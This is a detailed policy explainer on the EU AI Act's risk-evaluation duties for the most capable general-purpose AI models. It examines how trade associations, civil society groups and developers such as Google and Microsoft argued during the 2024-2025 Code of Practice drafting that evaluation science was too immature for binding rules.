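# Claims that frontier AI risk evaluation is too immature for binding EU rules

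## What does EU law require developers to evaluate?

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and entered into force on 1 August 2024. Chapter V requires companies that build the most capable AI models to evaluate them for large-scale risks and reduce any they find. During 2024 and 2025, while outside experts worked out the practical details, technology companies and trade associations argued that the science of evaluation was too immature for some or all of these duties. Many of the companies already had safety policies that relied on the same kind of evaluation. The disputed legal text is short, and much of it is vague.

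### Which models fall under the rules

A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks and that other firms can build into many different products. Large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, are the usual example. The legal definition contains no number, so the European Commission, the EU's executive, added one in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission treats it as a sign that a model is general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, the usual measure of computing effort) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech still doesn't count as general-purpose, however much computation its training used.

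A company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market under its own name is a "provider", wherever it is based. Article 53 of the Act requires every provider to keep technical documentation, give information about the model to firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Only providers of a smaller class, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" (systemic-risk models for short), have to evaluate risks.

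The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of these models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This threshold rises as the field advances. The risk must also be able to spread at scale and have a significant effect on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that this legal category is flexible but uncertain, and that the Act builds in uncertainty that it might have resolved.

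The law uses training computation as a rough stand-in for capability. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's edition, presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the general-purpose figure. *Recital 111*, in the same edition, describes training computation as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and says the Commission is to adjust the threshold over time and add benchmarks. (Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law; they guide its interpretation but impose no duties.) Lawmakers also acknowledge in this recital that people may understand the full range of a model's capabilities better after its release than before.

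*Article 52*, in the European Commission's edition, requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission puts the burden of proof on the provider, expects supporting benchmark results (actual or forecast), and does not accept existing safeguards as a reason for exemption. Test results can therefore affect which models the rules cover.

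*From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, July 2025), a policy brief from the think tank interface, puts the number of models above the threshold at about 33. The experts who worked out the rules had expected them to apply to 5 to 15 providers. Soder and Prović call this a notable discrepancy, but the figures are not strictly comparable because one provider can have several models above the threshold.

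### The evaluation duty

Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, protect the models and their physical infrastructure against cyberattack, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

Article 55(1)(a) requires providers to evaluate their models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". They must conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave or give harmful help. The stated purpose is to identify and mitigate systemic risks. Article 55 does not list specific tests or set a pass mark or minimum effort.

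The quoted phrase makes two demands that are in tension. A standardised protocol is a procedure that different testers have agreed on and can repeat, and reaching agreement takes time. The state of the art means the best methods available, which in a young field may be neither agreed on nor stable. The European Commission's *General FAQ* reduces the tension a little by paraphrasing the duty as evaluation with "standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools", so that only the tools have to be state of the art.

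When lawmakers adopted this wording in June 2024, standardised protocols for systemic risks were largely missing. Officials acknowledged the gap only later, and indirectly. In March 2025, the experts drafting the detailed rules wrote in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that determining the most effective methods for understanding and ensuring model safety "remains an evolving challenge". In July 2025, the Commission wrote that the "ecosystem of external model evaluators is still developing" and that their methods might at first be inconsistent. It promised to take this into account in enforcement and to work out a common approach if necessary. The Commission, which enforces the duty, thus conceded part of the companies' argument, though its remark concerns outside evaluators and doesn't address the quality of developers' own testing.

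A harmonised standard would have closed the gap. This is a technical standard that the Commission requests from the European standards bodies, and under EU law any company that follows it is presumed to comply. Soder and Prović note that writing one can take years, far longer than the time available before the duties began.

How much the missing protocols matter in law is debatable. Read strictly, Article 55(1)(a) requires providers to follow protocols that barely existed, but it can also be read more leniently as requiring them to use the best and most widely accepted methods available. Article 55(1)(b), which requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, does not mention protocols. A provider that could show that no standardised test existed for a risk would still have to assess that risk by other means. The immaturity of the science is therefore a stronger objection to particular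 testing requirements than to the obligation to assess risk.

Article 55 also does not settle who does the testing, or when. The guidance in *Recital 114* (European Commission edition) is that providers should evaluate a model in particular before first placing it on the market, and should test adversarially "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". On its face, this wording lets a provider rely on its own staff. External assessment (evaluation by people independent of the developer) became one of the contested points after the first draft of the detailed rules would have had signatories ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment". The Decoder pointed out at the time, in *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*, that the Act did not yet provide for such audits. Separately, under *Article 92* (Mishcon de Reya's copy), the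 AI Office can evaluate models itself when the information a provider has supplied is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, and the Commission may appoint independent experts for the work.

The European Commission also expects developers to assess risk throughout a model's life, which it counts from the start of the large pre-training run, the main training phase. It expects more thorough assessments at regular intervals and before key decisions.

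The term "dangerous-capability evaluation" comes from outside the Act and recurs throughout the dispute. It means a test of whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. Testers might check whether the model gives a novice real help towards a biological weapon, or whether it can break into a computer network on its own.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests for certain capabilities and which safeguards each one calls for. OpenAI and Anthropic both had one before the EU finalized its detailed rules, which also require a framework. Soder and Prović observe that the required framework mirrors such policies but adds specifics, such as risk thresholds set in advance.

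### The binding Act and the voluntary Code

Those detailed rules are the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code). The Act binds every provider, and following the Code is a voluntary way for a company to show that it meets the Act's duties. The Code has three chapters, and the one on safety and security matters only to providers of systemic-risk models. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for its purpose.

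If a company signs the Code, the European Commission concentrates on checking whether the company keeps to it. When setting a fine, the Commission may also count in the company's favour the commitments it has carried out. But signing does not prove compliance. Only a harmonised standard carries a legal presumption of compliance, and the Code is a temporary tool until one exists.

A company that does not sign the Code keeps all of its duties under the Act, including evaluation. It must show compliance by "other adequate means" and report its measures to the AI Office. The European Commission also expects the company to explain why those measures suffice, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the Code, and warns that non-signatories may face more requests for information and for access to their models. In practice, the Code is the standard even for companies that reject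 it, which helps explain why companies fought over its wording even though signing was voluntary.

Most of the large developers have signed the code of practice. As of April 2026, the European Commission listed Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta is not on the list.

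### Who wrote the Code, and when

Thirteen experts wrote the Code as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. The AI Office selected them for their expertise and independence, which included having no financial interests. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical risk mitigation, Matthias Samwald chaired the group on risk assessment, and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake chaired the group on governance. An opening consultation drew 427 submissions. According to the European Commission's third draft, the first draft drew 354 submissions and the second drew 336. Around a thousand participants from industry, universities, civil society and governments could also speak in working-group meetings. Model providers had extra workshops with the chairs, and the Commission announced that the first of these would run under Chatham House rules,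 which let participants use what they hear but not say who said it. The AI Office promised only high-level minutes of the meetings, so the documents that companies and associations wrote are better evidence of who argued what.

Industry groups found successive drafts of the code too restrictive, while safety advocates thought the drafters deferred too much to companies, as Andrews reported in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A group of members of the European Parliament complained that nobody had consulted Parliament on significant late changes, while most providers had reportedly seen the full final draft.

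| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 30 September 2024 | Drafting of the Code begins with an online plenary |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft |
| 2 May 2025 | Legal deadline for the Code |
| 10 July 2025 | Final text |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers begin to apply |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers begin |
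| 2 August 2027 | Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply |

The European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024) gave participants two weeks to comment. The final text came almost ten weeks after the deadline in *Article 56*, and only 23 days before the duties began. Providers could therefore complain about lack of time, which is a separate complaint from one about the state of the science. The duties would have applied even if the Code had not been finished, and Article 56 let the Commission set common rules itself if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025.

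### Fines and enforcement

*Article 101* in the European Commission's edition of the AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is €3 billion for a company with a turnover of €100 billion, and €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, for example by breaching its duties under the Act or refusing the Commission access to a model for an evaluation. The Commission must hear the provider first and keep the fine proportionate, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

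The duties applied from August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. It also said that it would treat signatories who had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Its enforcement powers began on schedule, days after the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended other parts of the Act. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission describes its "first tool of choice" as technical dialogue with providers about how they assess and mitigate risk. If dialogue is not enough, it can demand information or access, order mitigation, impose fines, and have a model withdrawn from the market.

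## Who argued that the science was unsettled, and in which documents?

Except for Microsoft, whose papers to the German government are a separate case, the large AI developers left little public record of making this argument. Trade associations made it more often, usually in a sentence or two. Between September 2024 and July 2025, companies and associations complained mainly that the Code went beyond the Act, added copyright duties and put trade secrets at risk. When they discussed the science, they made four claims: the risks are speculative, the tests are unreliable, qualified outside testers are scarce, and some risks depend so heavily on how people use a model that testing the model alone cannot measure them. Each claim would justify a different change to the rules. Some of the bluntest versions came from a civil liberties group and from a company that wanted more outside scrutiny.

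### What is on the public record

The AI Office collected written comments on the drafts in confidence, as it stated on the survey form for the first draft. One completed form is public because ACT (2024), an association of app developers, posted its answers online. Much of what the developers wrote to the drafters has never been made public.

The German parliament's lobby register fills part of the gap, since it publishes position papers that lobbyists send to ministries and members of parliament. Google's entry on the Code, Lobbyregister's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2024), has six papers attached, totalling 130 pages. Google sent 11 pages to the economics ministry on 23 October 2024, before the first draft existed. On 15 January 2025, almost four weeks after the second draft, it sent the same ministry a 102-page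 paper; its date and length suggest that it was a detailed response to that draft. Three papers followed on 17 February, one of seven pages and one of two pages for the finance ministry and a single page for members of parliament. Google sent another seven pages to the digital ministry on 25 February.

The two shortest papers contain Google's case to politicians and finance officials. Neither includes an argument about the maturity of the science. But together they make up only three of the 130 pages, and summaries that short could easily omit a technical point, so the absence of one is weak evidence about Google's overall position.

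Other papers came to light through leaks. *Coded for Privileged Access*, which Corporate Europe Observatory published with the German group LobbyControl on 30 April 2025, includes extracts from confidential papers by Meta, Google, Microsoft and the employers' federation BusinessEurope. The investigation is mainly about access to the drafters. Fifteen US companies made up nearly half the reported invitation list for the developers' workshops with them, while most other participants had to submit questions in advance and could react in meetings only with emojis. A Commission spokesman quoted in Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* denied any "structural favouring". Google had complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outweighed the model developers.

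Both groups campaign against corporate lobbying and picked their extracts to illustrate it. The extracts are good evidence of what the companies asked for, but much weaker evidence that the companies never made a particular argument.

### Speculative risks

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank within the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, made this claim before drafting of the Code began. Its *Submission to the Multi-stakeholder Consultation ‘Future-Proof AI Act’*, sent to the AI Office in September 2024, asked officials to separate actual from speculative risk and to aim developers' duties mainly at risks already observed and documented. The think tank did not object to research into possible future risks, but it wanted compulsory work to address known threats first. It also wanted the Code to start from what companies could already do and expand through revisions,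 the way software firms release a minimal product and improve it.

Developers test models partly to find out whether a suspected risk is real, but under a strict version of this proposal, a developer could wait until somebody had used a model in a biological attack before checking whether the model helps with one. Waiting for evidence is reasonable when harms are frequent and small, because the evidence comes quickly and with little damage, but it defeats the purpose of testing when harms are rare and severe. The proposal also fits poorly with the Act, whose definition of systemic risk covers foreseeable harm as well as harm that has already happened.

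The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade body with nearly 400 member companies, made a milder request in its *Multi-stakeholder Consultation on Trustworthy General Purpose AI*, sent to the AI Office on 18 September 2024. SIIA wanted the Code to take account of "marginal risk", the danger that a model adds compared with the next best alternative. If an attacker can get the same help from a search engine, the marginal risk is close to zero. Marginal risk is sensible to measure, but it makes testing harder because a tester has to establish what people can do both with and without the model.

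Civil society groups raised the same doubt about speculative risks but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. CDT Europe (2024), the Brussels organisation of the Center for Democracy and Technology, told the drafters that their first list of risks favoured "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over documented harm to fundamental rights. The list began with cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and ended with discrimination. CDT Europe saw no clear evidence that current or imminent models added much to the danger from such weapons or from cyberattacks. It relied on two 2024 publications about openly released models, a survey by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues and a US government report. Such findings provide little evidence about the stronger models that developers release afterwards.

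CDT Europe accepted that risk combines likelihood and severity, but objected that the drafters had let the possible size of a catastrophe make up for the lack of evidence that one was likely. It argued that developers have limited staff and money and would use them on whatever risks the Code listed first. So it asked the drafters to broaden the definition of discrimination and add child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate imagery, invasions of privacy and mass surveillance to the list. It also asked them either to rank the risks by strength of evidence or to make clear that the order meant nothing. CDT Europe also worried that a developer required to prevent vaguely defined "disinformation" might suppress legitimate speech.

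Hugging Face, which runs a widely used platform for sharing open models, commented on each category in the first draft's list. Its *EU AI Act* (2024), a summary of those comments published on 12 December, called loss of control "a speculative notion without a clear definition or threat model". (Loss of control means that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system; a threat model is an account of how the harm would come about.) The company regarded help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as a remote concern, citing recent work, and pointed out that the automated use of AI in research, another item on the list, is not in itself a risk. It thought only cyberattack and discrimination rested on specific accounts of harm, and it doubted that even those harms could be tied to measurable features of a model.

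Hugging Face was more worried about accidental harm from immature products at very large scale. One of its examples was a worldwide outage caused by faulty AI-written code, comparable to the 2024 failure of the security firm CrowdStrike's software. Another was a public authority relying on a model to summarise people's histories when assigning benefits.

Hugging Face also suggested that the speculative categories got onto the list because several large developers had already published safety frameworks covering them, so drafters seeking consensus could assume the companies would accept them. This is a guess about motives, but it suggests that industry helped shape the list, rather than officials imposing speculative risks over its objections. Hugging Face has its own interest in the matter, since many of its users are small developers. It argued that large firms can absorb compliance work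 on ill-defined risks, while small ones depend on shared methods and evidence.

Lack of evidence also doesn't explain the request Google and Microsoft made. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, both companies told EU member states, in identical wording, that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" should move from the mandatory risks to the optional ones. The third draft made that change. Yet CDT Europe had cited extensive research on bias in existing models, and Hugging Face had counted discrimination among the better-grounded categories. The two companies may have had another reason, perhaps that discrimination depends on how a product uses a model.

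### Unreliable tests

SIIA's submission, a three-page letter, contains the clearest statement by a trade association that the science is young. SIIA asked the AI Office to leave room for developments in "measurement science (which remains in its infancy for advanced AI models)". Measurement science is the work of establishing how to measure something so that different testers get comparable results. SIIA wanted a framework for assessing and reducing risk that can change as methods improve. It did not ask the EU to drop or delay the evaluation duty.

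It did ask for the first Code to reflect the best practices that developers already followed, arguing that these embodied technical expertise and a close understanding of each model. That is hard to reconcile with the remark that the science is in its infancy. If nobody yet knows how to measure advanced models well, developers' practices rest on the same young science. The argument supports a Code that officials can revise quickly, but it gives no reason to treat current industry practice as good enough.

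eco, a German-based association of the internet industry with about a thousand members, touched on the point in March 2025. In eco's *Positionpaper on the third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), it remarked that some of the risks were "difficult to operationalise or assess". To operationalise a risk is to turn a general worry into something a tester can measure. eco gave harmful manipulation as an example of a term that was too broad, and it credited the drafters with having already narrowed the list and dealt with some of the difficulty.

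Bitkom (2025), the German digital industry association, made the most specific version of the argument on 10 July 2025, the day the final Code appeared. It objected to "open-ended risk identification", the duty to keep searching for any risk that a very capable model might conceivably cause. Susanne Dehmel, a member of its management, said in a German-language press statement that there are often hardly any established methods for identifying and assessing risks to fundamental rights and to society. She said that this, combined with vague definitions, created new legal uncertainty for European providers. Bitkom wanted better-defined testing duties and much less paperwork, but it welcomed the drafters' decision to set goals for safety and security without dictating methods.

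Dehmel's claim covers only fundamental rights and society, where people can disagree even about what counts as a harmful result. It leaves out cyberattacks and weapons, which makes it easier to defend. A tester can check whether a model breaks into a practice network, but no comparable exercise shows whether a model will damage democratic debate.

SIIA, eco and Bitkom complained that agreed methods were missing, but they named no test that had given a wrong result and cited no research on evaluation. Hugging Face came closer to criticising the tests themselves. It argued that a few developers had chosen, framed and measured the risks on their own, often through elaborate scenarios with little connection to realistic conditions, and without making claims specific enough to disprove. It proposed taking some control away from the developers by having outside researchers, such as the AI Office's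 scientific panel, direct the work and having developers give them timely information.

*Putting Simplification into Action*, a joint statement to EU policymakers by ten associations in spring 2025, treated missing standards as a point in the Code's favour. The signatories, who included the Business Software Alliance (BSA), the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), CCIA Europe and DOT Europe, described the Code as potentially valuable "in an area where relevant standards are lacking or only beginning to emerge". When a legal duty has no technical standard behind it, a company benefits from a document that explains what regulators will accept. The associations' complaint was about the Code's contents, which they wanted to be shorter and less prescriptive.

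### Scarce outside testers

Industry criticized mandatory external assessment more than any other evaluation duty. The drafters kept it from the first draft through the third. Seven industry documents criticize it: three by CCIA Europe (the European office of the Computer & Communications Industry Association), two by Google, eco's position paper, and the joint statement of the ten associations. None cites unreliable tests as a reason.

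Their main reason was legal. CCIA Europe complained in *EU’s GPAI Code* (2024), a statement on the second draft dated 19 December, that the drafters had revived an idea lawmakers had rejected during the negotiations on the Act. eco pointed to recital 114, which lets developers choose between internal and external testing. Beyond the lobby groups, a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2025), a site for legal scholarship, supported this reading and treated outside evaluators as a new obligation with no basis in Article 55. A defender of the draft could reply that Article 55 requires evaluation to reflect the state of the art, and that independent checking is part of good practice in most kinds of testing. Better science would not settle this dispute, because it is about what the law requires.

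Confidentiality was the other recurring reason. eco warned that giving outside auditors extensive insight into a model could endanger trade secrets and the model's security. Google's two-page paper for the finance ministry, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, raises the same concern about intellectual property. The one-page German paper for members of parliament, *AI Act Code of Practice*, objects that compulsory third-party assessment at every step of development is bureaucratic and contradicts the Act's risk-based approach.

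Only Google came close to saying that there were too few qualified testers. In its two-page paper, it warned that mandatory third-party assessments would create "bottlenecks", but didn't say whether it meant a shortage of competent evaluators or the time that any outside review takes. In the next sentence, Google recommended "independent testing" instead, without explaining how that differs from a third-party assessment. It may have meant testing that the developer arranges voluntarily.

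eco argued almost the reverse of scarcity. Developers, it wrote, already have the expertise to evaluate their models internally and an interest in keeping risks low. Where it did raise the supply of experts, it was talking about the developers' own staff: the third draft set qualifications for members of evaluation teams, such as a PhD, and eco thought smaller companies would struggle to meet them. CCIA also found the rules on evaluation teams too prescriptive.

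Industry made little use of the argument that the science was unsettled. Even the Commission conceded in July 2025 that outside evaluation was still immature, which gave companies strong support for opposing external assessment on scientific grounds. CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025), a reaction to the final text published that same month, instead called the provisions on external evaluation "overly prescriptive and disproportionate".

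### Risks that depend on use

Several critics argued that certain risks arise only in an AI system, meaning a finished product such as a chatbot with its instructions, filters and users. In their view, a developer who tests only the model, the trained network inside that product, learns little about those risks.

Harmful manipulation was the standard example. In *How to Finalise the GPAI Code*, a post about the third draft on its Disruptive Competition Project blog, CCIA wrote that the risk as worded "cannot be reasonably assessed" at model level unless the Code explicitly linked it to manipulation that stems from a model's high-impact capabilities. A tighter definition could therefore have met the objection. eco went further and proposed moving the duty to the level of systems where possible, since no developer can foresee every use. Google recommended in a two-page paper that the list be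 limited to risks that developers can effectively mitigate at model level. This recommendation concerns prevention and does not directly address measurement, since a developer might measure a risk well and still be unable to prevent it.

Hugging Face, which had no wish to shield large developers, agreed about persuasion and manipulation, which it considered too dependent on context to test meaningfully on the model alone. This is a good argument, because an experiment can measure whether people change their minds after reading a model's arguments but reveals much less about an election, where the effect also depends on who sends the messages, how many people see them and whether anyone rebuts them. The argument is weaker for a skill such as finding flaws in software, which a developer can test by giving the model ordinary tools and a target.

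CCIA's second objection is in tension with its first. CCIA opposed the third draft's call for evaluations that take account of a model's integration into systems, because developers can't see what their customers do with a model. If developers can't assess manipulation in the bare model and shouldn't have to consider the product around it, the companies that build on the model are left to assess it. Those companies would need to know a good deal about how the developer trained and tested the model. Yet CCIA also criticised the Code's call for "additional information" for such companies as vague, and eco wanted developers to pass on only what was indispensable.

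CDT Europe and Hugging Face responded to the same difficulty by asking for more disclosure. CDT Europe objected that the first draft reserved many details of training and testing for the AI Office, and wanted companies that deploy models to receive them too. Hugging Face thought developers should give those companies enough access to evaluate a model in the setting where they use it. Corporate Europe Observatory reported that civil society groups had also protested in an open letter against shifting assessment solely onto the builders of AI systems. It described this shift as a long-standing aim of large technology companies.

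### Copyright, cost and trade secrets

The documents below, listed by date, contain an identifiable objection to risk assessment or evaluation. "None" means that the document makes no claim about the state of the science.

| Document | Date and addressee | Main target | Claim about the science | Change requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIIA | 18 September 2024, AI Office | Burdens beyond current practice | Measurement science is in its infancy | Flexible Code, marginal-risk test |
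| Center for Data Innovation | September 2024, AI Office | Duties on speculative risks | Some risks are unobserved | Focus on known risks, expand in steps |
| CDT Europe | Late 2024, drafters | Choice and order of risks | Little evidence for catastrophic risks | More risks to rights, ranking by evidence |
| Hugging Face | 12 December 2024, drafters and public | List of risks | No scientific consensus; some risks depend on context | Independent research, more disclosure |
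| CCIA Europe | 19 December 2024, Commission | Third-party assessment, copyright | None | More time, Commission control of drafting |
| Google, *AI Act Code of Practice* | 17 February 2025, members of parliament | Scope, disclosure, third-party assessment | None | Fundamental revision |
| Google, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* | 17 February 2025, finance ministry | Copyright, disclosure, third-party assessment | "Bottlenecks"; limits of the model level | No mandatory third parties, shorter risk list |
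| eco | 28 March 2025, general position paper | External assessment, copyright, disclosure | Some risks are hard to assess | Voluntary external tests, looser staff rules |
| Disruptive Competition Project | Spring 2025, public | Measures beyond the Act | Manipulation is hard to assess at model level | Strict alignment with the Act |
| *Putting Simplification into Action* | Spring 2025, EU policymakers | Third parties, reporting, copyright | Standards are missing or new | Simpler Code, time to comply |
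| CCIA Europe | 10 July 2025, press | Copyright, external evaluation | None | More time, unspecified improvements |
| Bitkom | 10 July 2025, press | Open-ended search for risks | Few methods for rights and societal risks | Clearer duties, less paperwork |

The table makes the scientific claims look more prominent than they were, because each gets its own cell however briefly its author mentioned it. Risk assessment is the subject of one of the five specific complaints in Google's one-page paper, and one of seven in the two-page version. Another complaint is about performance indicators that Google thought would distract from real safety work, and the rest are about copyright and the disclosure of data, model size, energy use and the like. eco gave two of its five thematic sections to risks and safety, but only a few sentences there concern whether anyone can assess the risks.

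Papers from the wider business world raised similar concerns. *Risks to Europe's Competitiveness within the General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), from the German industry federation BDI, warned on 31 March of costly reporting and compliance burdens. The next day, fifteen technology and business associations, including Bitkom, called for a "proportionate" Code in *A CoP that works for Europe* (2025). ACT's general comment on the first draft focused on the burden on small firms and asked for templates and lighter duties for them. The law firm Slaughter and May reported that industry's concerns about the third draft were copyright, transparency and "burdensome" external risk assessments.

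An anonymous insider who worked on AI governance at a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that they had seen companies resist external evaluation and risk mitigation, but that "it is nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". This is one person's impression from outside the companies, but a statement from industry supports it. BusinessEurope told the Swedish ministry responsible for AI policy that copyright was the "make or break" chapter because it touched on how developers collect the data for their models.

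### Developers' own statements

Meta opposed the Code most openly. In a confidential paper on the second draft, it called the text "regulatory overreach" and a significant threat to AI innovation in the EU, and its chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without major changes. Meta refused to sign in July 2025. Iyer (2025), in *Google says it will sign EU’s AI code of practice*, reports that it again cited "overreach" and said Europe was on the wrong path on AI. Nothing in the published extracts concerns the quality of evaluations.

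Google had also cast doubt on its participation, but announced on 30 July that it would sign. It accepted every measure in the Code, according to MLex's *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025). The Decoder reported that Google still worried about departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets.

OpenAI described the Code as a practical way to meet the EU's rules when it announced that it would sign. Anthropic, Mistral and Amazon also signed. No known public statement from the drafting period by any of these four companies, or by DigitalEurope, another large trade association, cites the state of the science as an argument against the evaluation duties. BSA and ITI appear only as signatories of the joint statement. All of these organizations may have made the argument in confidential survey responses, and the developers could also have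 made it in closed workshops. Participants who were not invited to those workshops told Corporate Europe Observatory that they never received the minutes, despite a commitment to share them.

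## What do Microsoft's papers to the German government show?

In April 2025, Microsoft told the German economics ministry that the science of AI evaluation was "nascent" and gave this as a reason not to make outside testing compulsory. In June, it told the ministry that capability evaluations were "the best metric" for judging what a model can do, which seems hard to reconcile with its April statement.

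### Nine papers on the AI Act

Microsoft's German subsidiary made both statements in short position papers. Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2026), the entry for its lobbying on the Act, lists nine papers totalling 44 pages. Six went to the economics ministry before the Code was final: one on 13 December 2024, two on 10 February 2025, one on 8 April, one on 6 June and one on 23 June. Microsoft's known statements on evaluation come from three of these six papers (the shorter February paper and those of 8 April and 23 June), which total ten pages. The other three total 22 pages, so Microsoft may have developed or qualified its position there.

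Although the ministry wasn't drafting the Code, governments could pass on companies' concerns to the chairs, who mention in the European Commission's third draft that they met representatives of the member states.

According to Lobbyregister's *Microsoft Deutschland GmbH* (2026), Microsoft belongs to eco and Bitkom and also helps its associations write position papers. The two associations' views may therefore not be independent of Microsoft's, although the register doesn't show who contributed to which paper.

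Microsoft's stated aims in Lobbyregister's *Internationale KI Governance und Aufsichtsstrukturen* (2025) include a global response to the dangers of increasingly autonomous systems and of AI that speeds up the development of chemical or biological weapons.

### February: access for outside evaluators

*Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, the two-page paper of 10 February, is mostly about how much detail the Code should contain. Under the second draft, developers would have given outside evaluators, on request, enough time, engineering support and computing budget, along with "non-restrictive" access to the model. Microsoft replied that this went "far beyond the still-evolving norms" of the industry, under which developers give selected assessors access on strict terms. It wanted the Code to recognise other arrangements, such as independent research and bug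 bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws).

Developers set those norms themselves, so this argument was about industry practice and only indirectly about science. Restricted access may reflect real security concerns, but a Code that never went beyond the norms would let developers decide how closely anyone checks their work.

Two other objections in the February paper relate more to the state of the field. Microsoft warned that a commitment to spend a fixed percentage of engineering hours would lock in current ways of assessing risk and discourage new techniques. It also opposed six-monthly reports on whether a company was following its framework and whether the framework was adequate, arguing that writing them would take safety staff away from engineering and research. These worries are reasonable when methods change quickly, and they are reasons to set goals rather than prescribe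 methods. The drafters moved partly in that direction. The European Commission's third draft has no numerical performance indicators, and its principles call for recognising less burdensome methods that a developer can show to be at least as safe.

### April: external assessment

Microsoft discussed evaluation in much more detail in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, its five-page paper of 8 April. Four of the paper's eight headline recommendations concern how developers test models. The third draft required independent external assessment before a systemic-risk model went on the market, unless the model could "be deemed sufficiently safe". Like eco, Microsoft objected that recital 114 lets developers choose between internal and external testing. It added that "AI evaluation science and standards are nascent", that few outsiders are expert in assessing model-level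 systemic risks, and that criteria for valid external tests are still being developed.

*Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, also called the safety of frontier models a "still nascent field". The code's drafters accepted that knowledge was incomplete but drew the opposite conclusion. Their *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) invoked the precautionary principle for risks that could not be fully assessed with the available data.

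As with SIIA's letter, the same premise is also a reason to doubt developers' internal tests, but Microsoft did not suggest treating their results with more caution. It could reply that its staff know the model better and have fuller access to it. But they also work for the company that wants to release it, and Microsoft did not address this conflict of interest.

Microsoft proposed that the Code encourage external assessment before release when three conditions hold together:

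- The model poses additional risks compared with existing systemic-risk models.
- The developer lacks enough in-house expertise to assess the relevant risks.
- The developer can find qualified external assessors.

The requirement that a developer lack expertise would exclude most of the largest companies, which also tend to build the most capable models. Under it, outside assessors would make up for missing skills, whereas the usual reason for an independent check is that people judge their own work too kindly. Finding out whether a model posed additional risks would itself require an evaluation, presumably by the developer. The assessors would also have to be qualified, but Microsoft wrote in the same paper that no standards yet exist for judging their readiness and quality. Even if all three conditions held, the Code would only encourage an external assessment. The drafters did not go that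 far. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI model providers see revised EU code of practice*, reported that a revised draft in June kept third-party evaluators and set conditions for using internal teams.

### April: credentials, manipulation and languages

In the April paper, Microsoft asked for the third draft's qualifications for evaluation teams, such as a PhD, to stay optional until "verifiable standards" exist. It saw no evidence that these qualifications identify good evaluators, and it noted that in large organisations researchers may design a test while security engineers run it. Of all Microsoft's requests, this one follows most directly from the claim that the science is young. It fits less well with the claim that expert assessors are few, because experts are hard to count reliably without an agreed way to recognise them, and looser criteria would increase the supply.

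Microsoft wanted harmful manipulation moved from the list of risks that every developer must assess to a list of factors to consider. Like CCIA, it argued that this risk is "especially difficult to measure at the model level". When the drafters chose the risks for the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they had already considered whether assessment methods existed or could reasonably be developed, and whether developers could meaningfully assess the risk. They put manipulation on the mandatory list, so the two sides disagreed less about these criteria than about whether manipulation met them.

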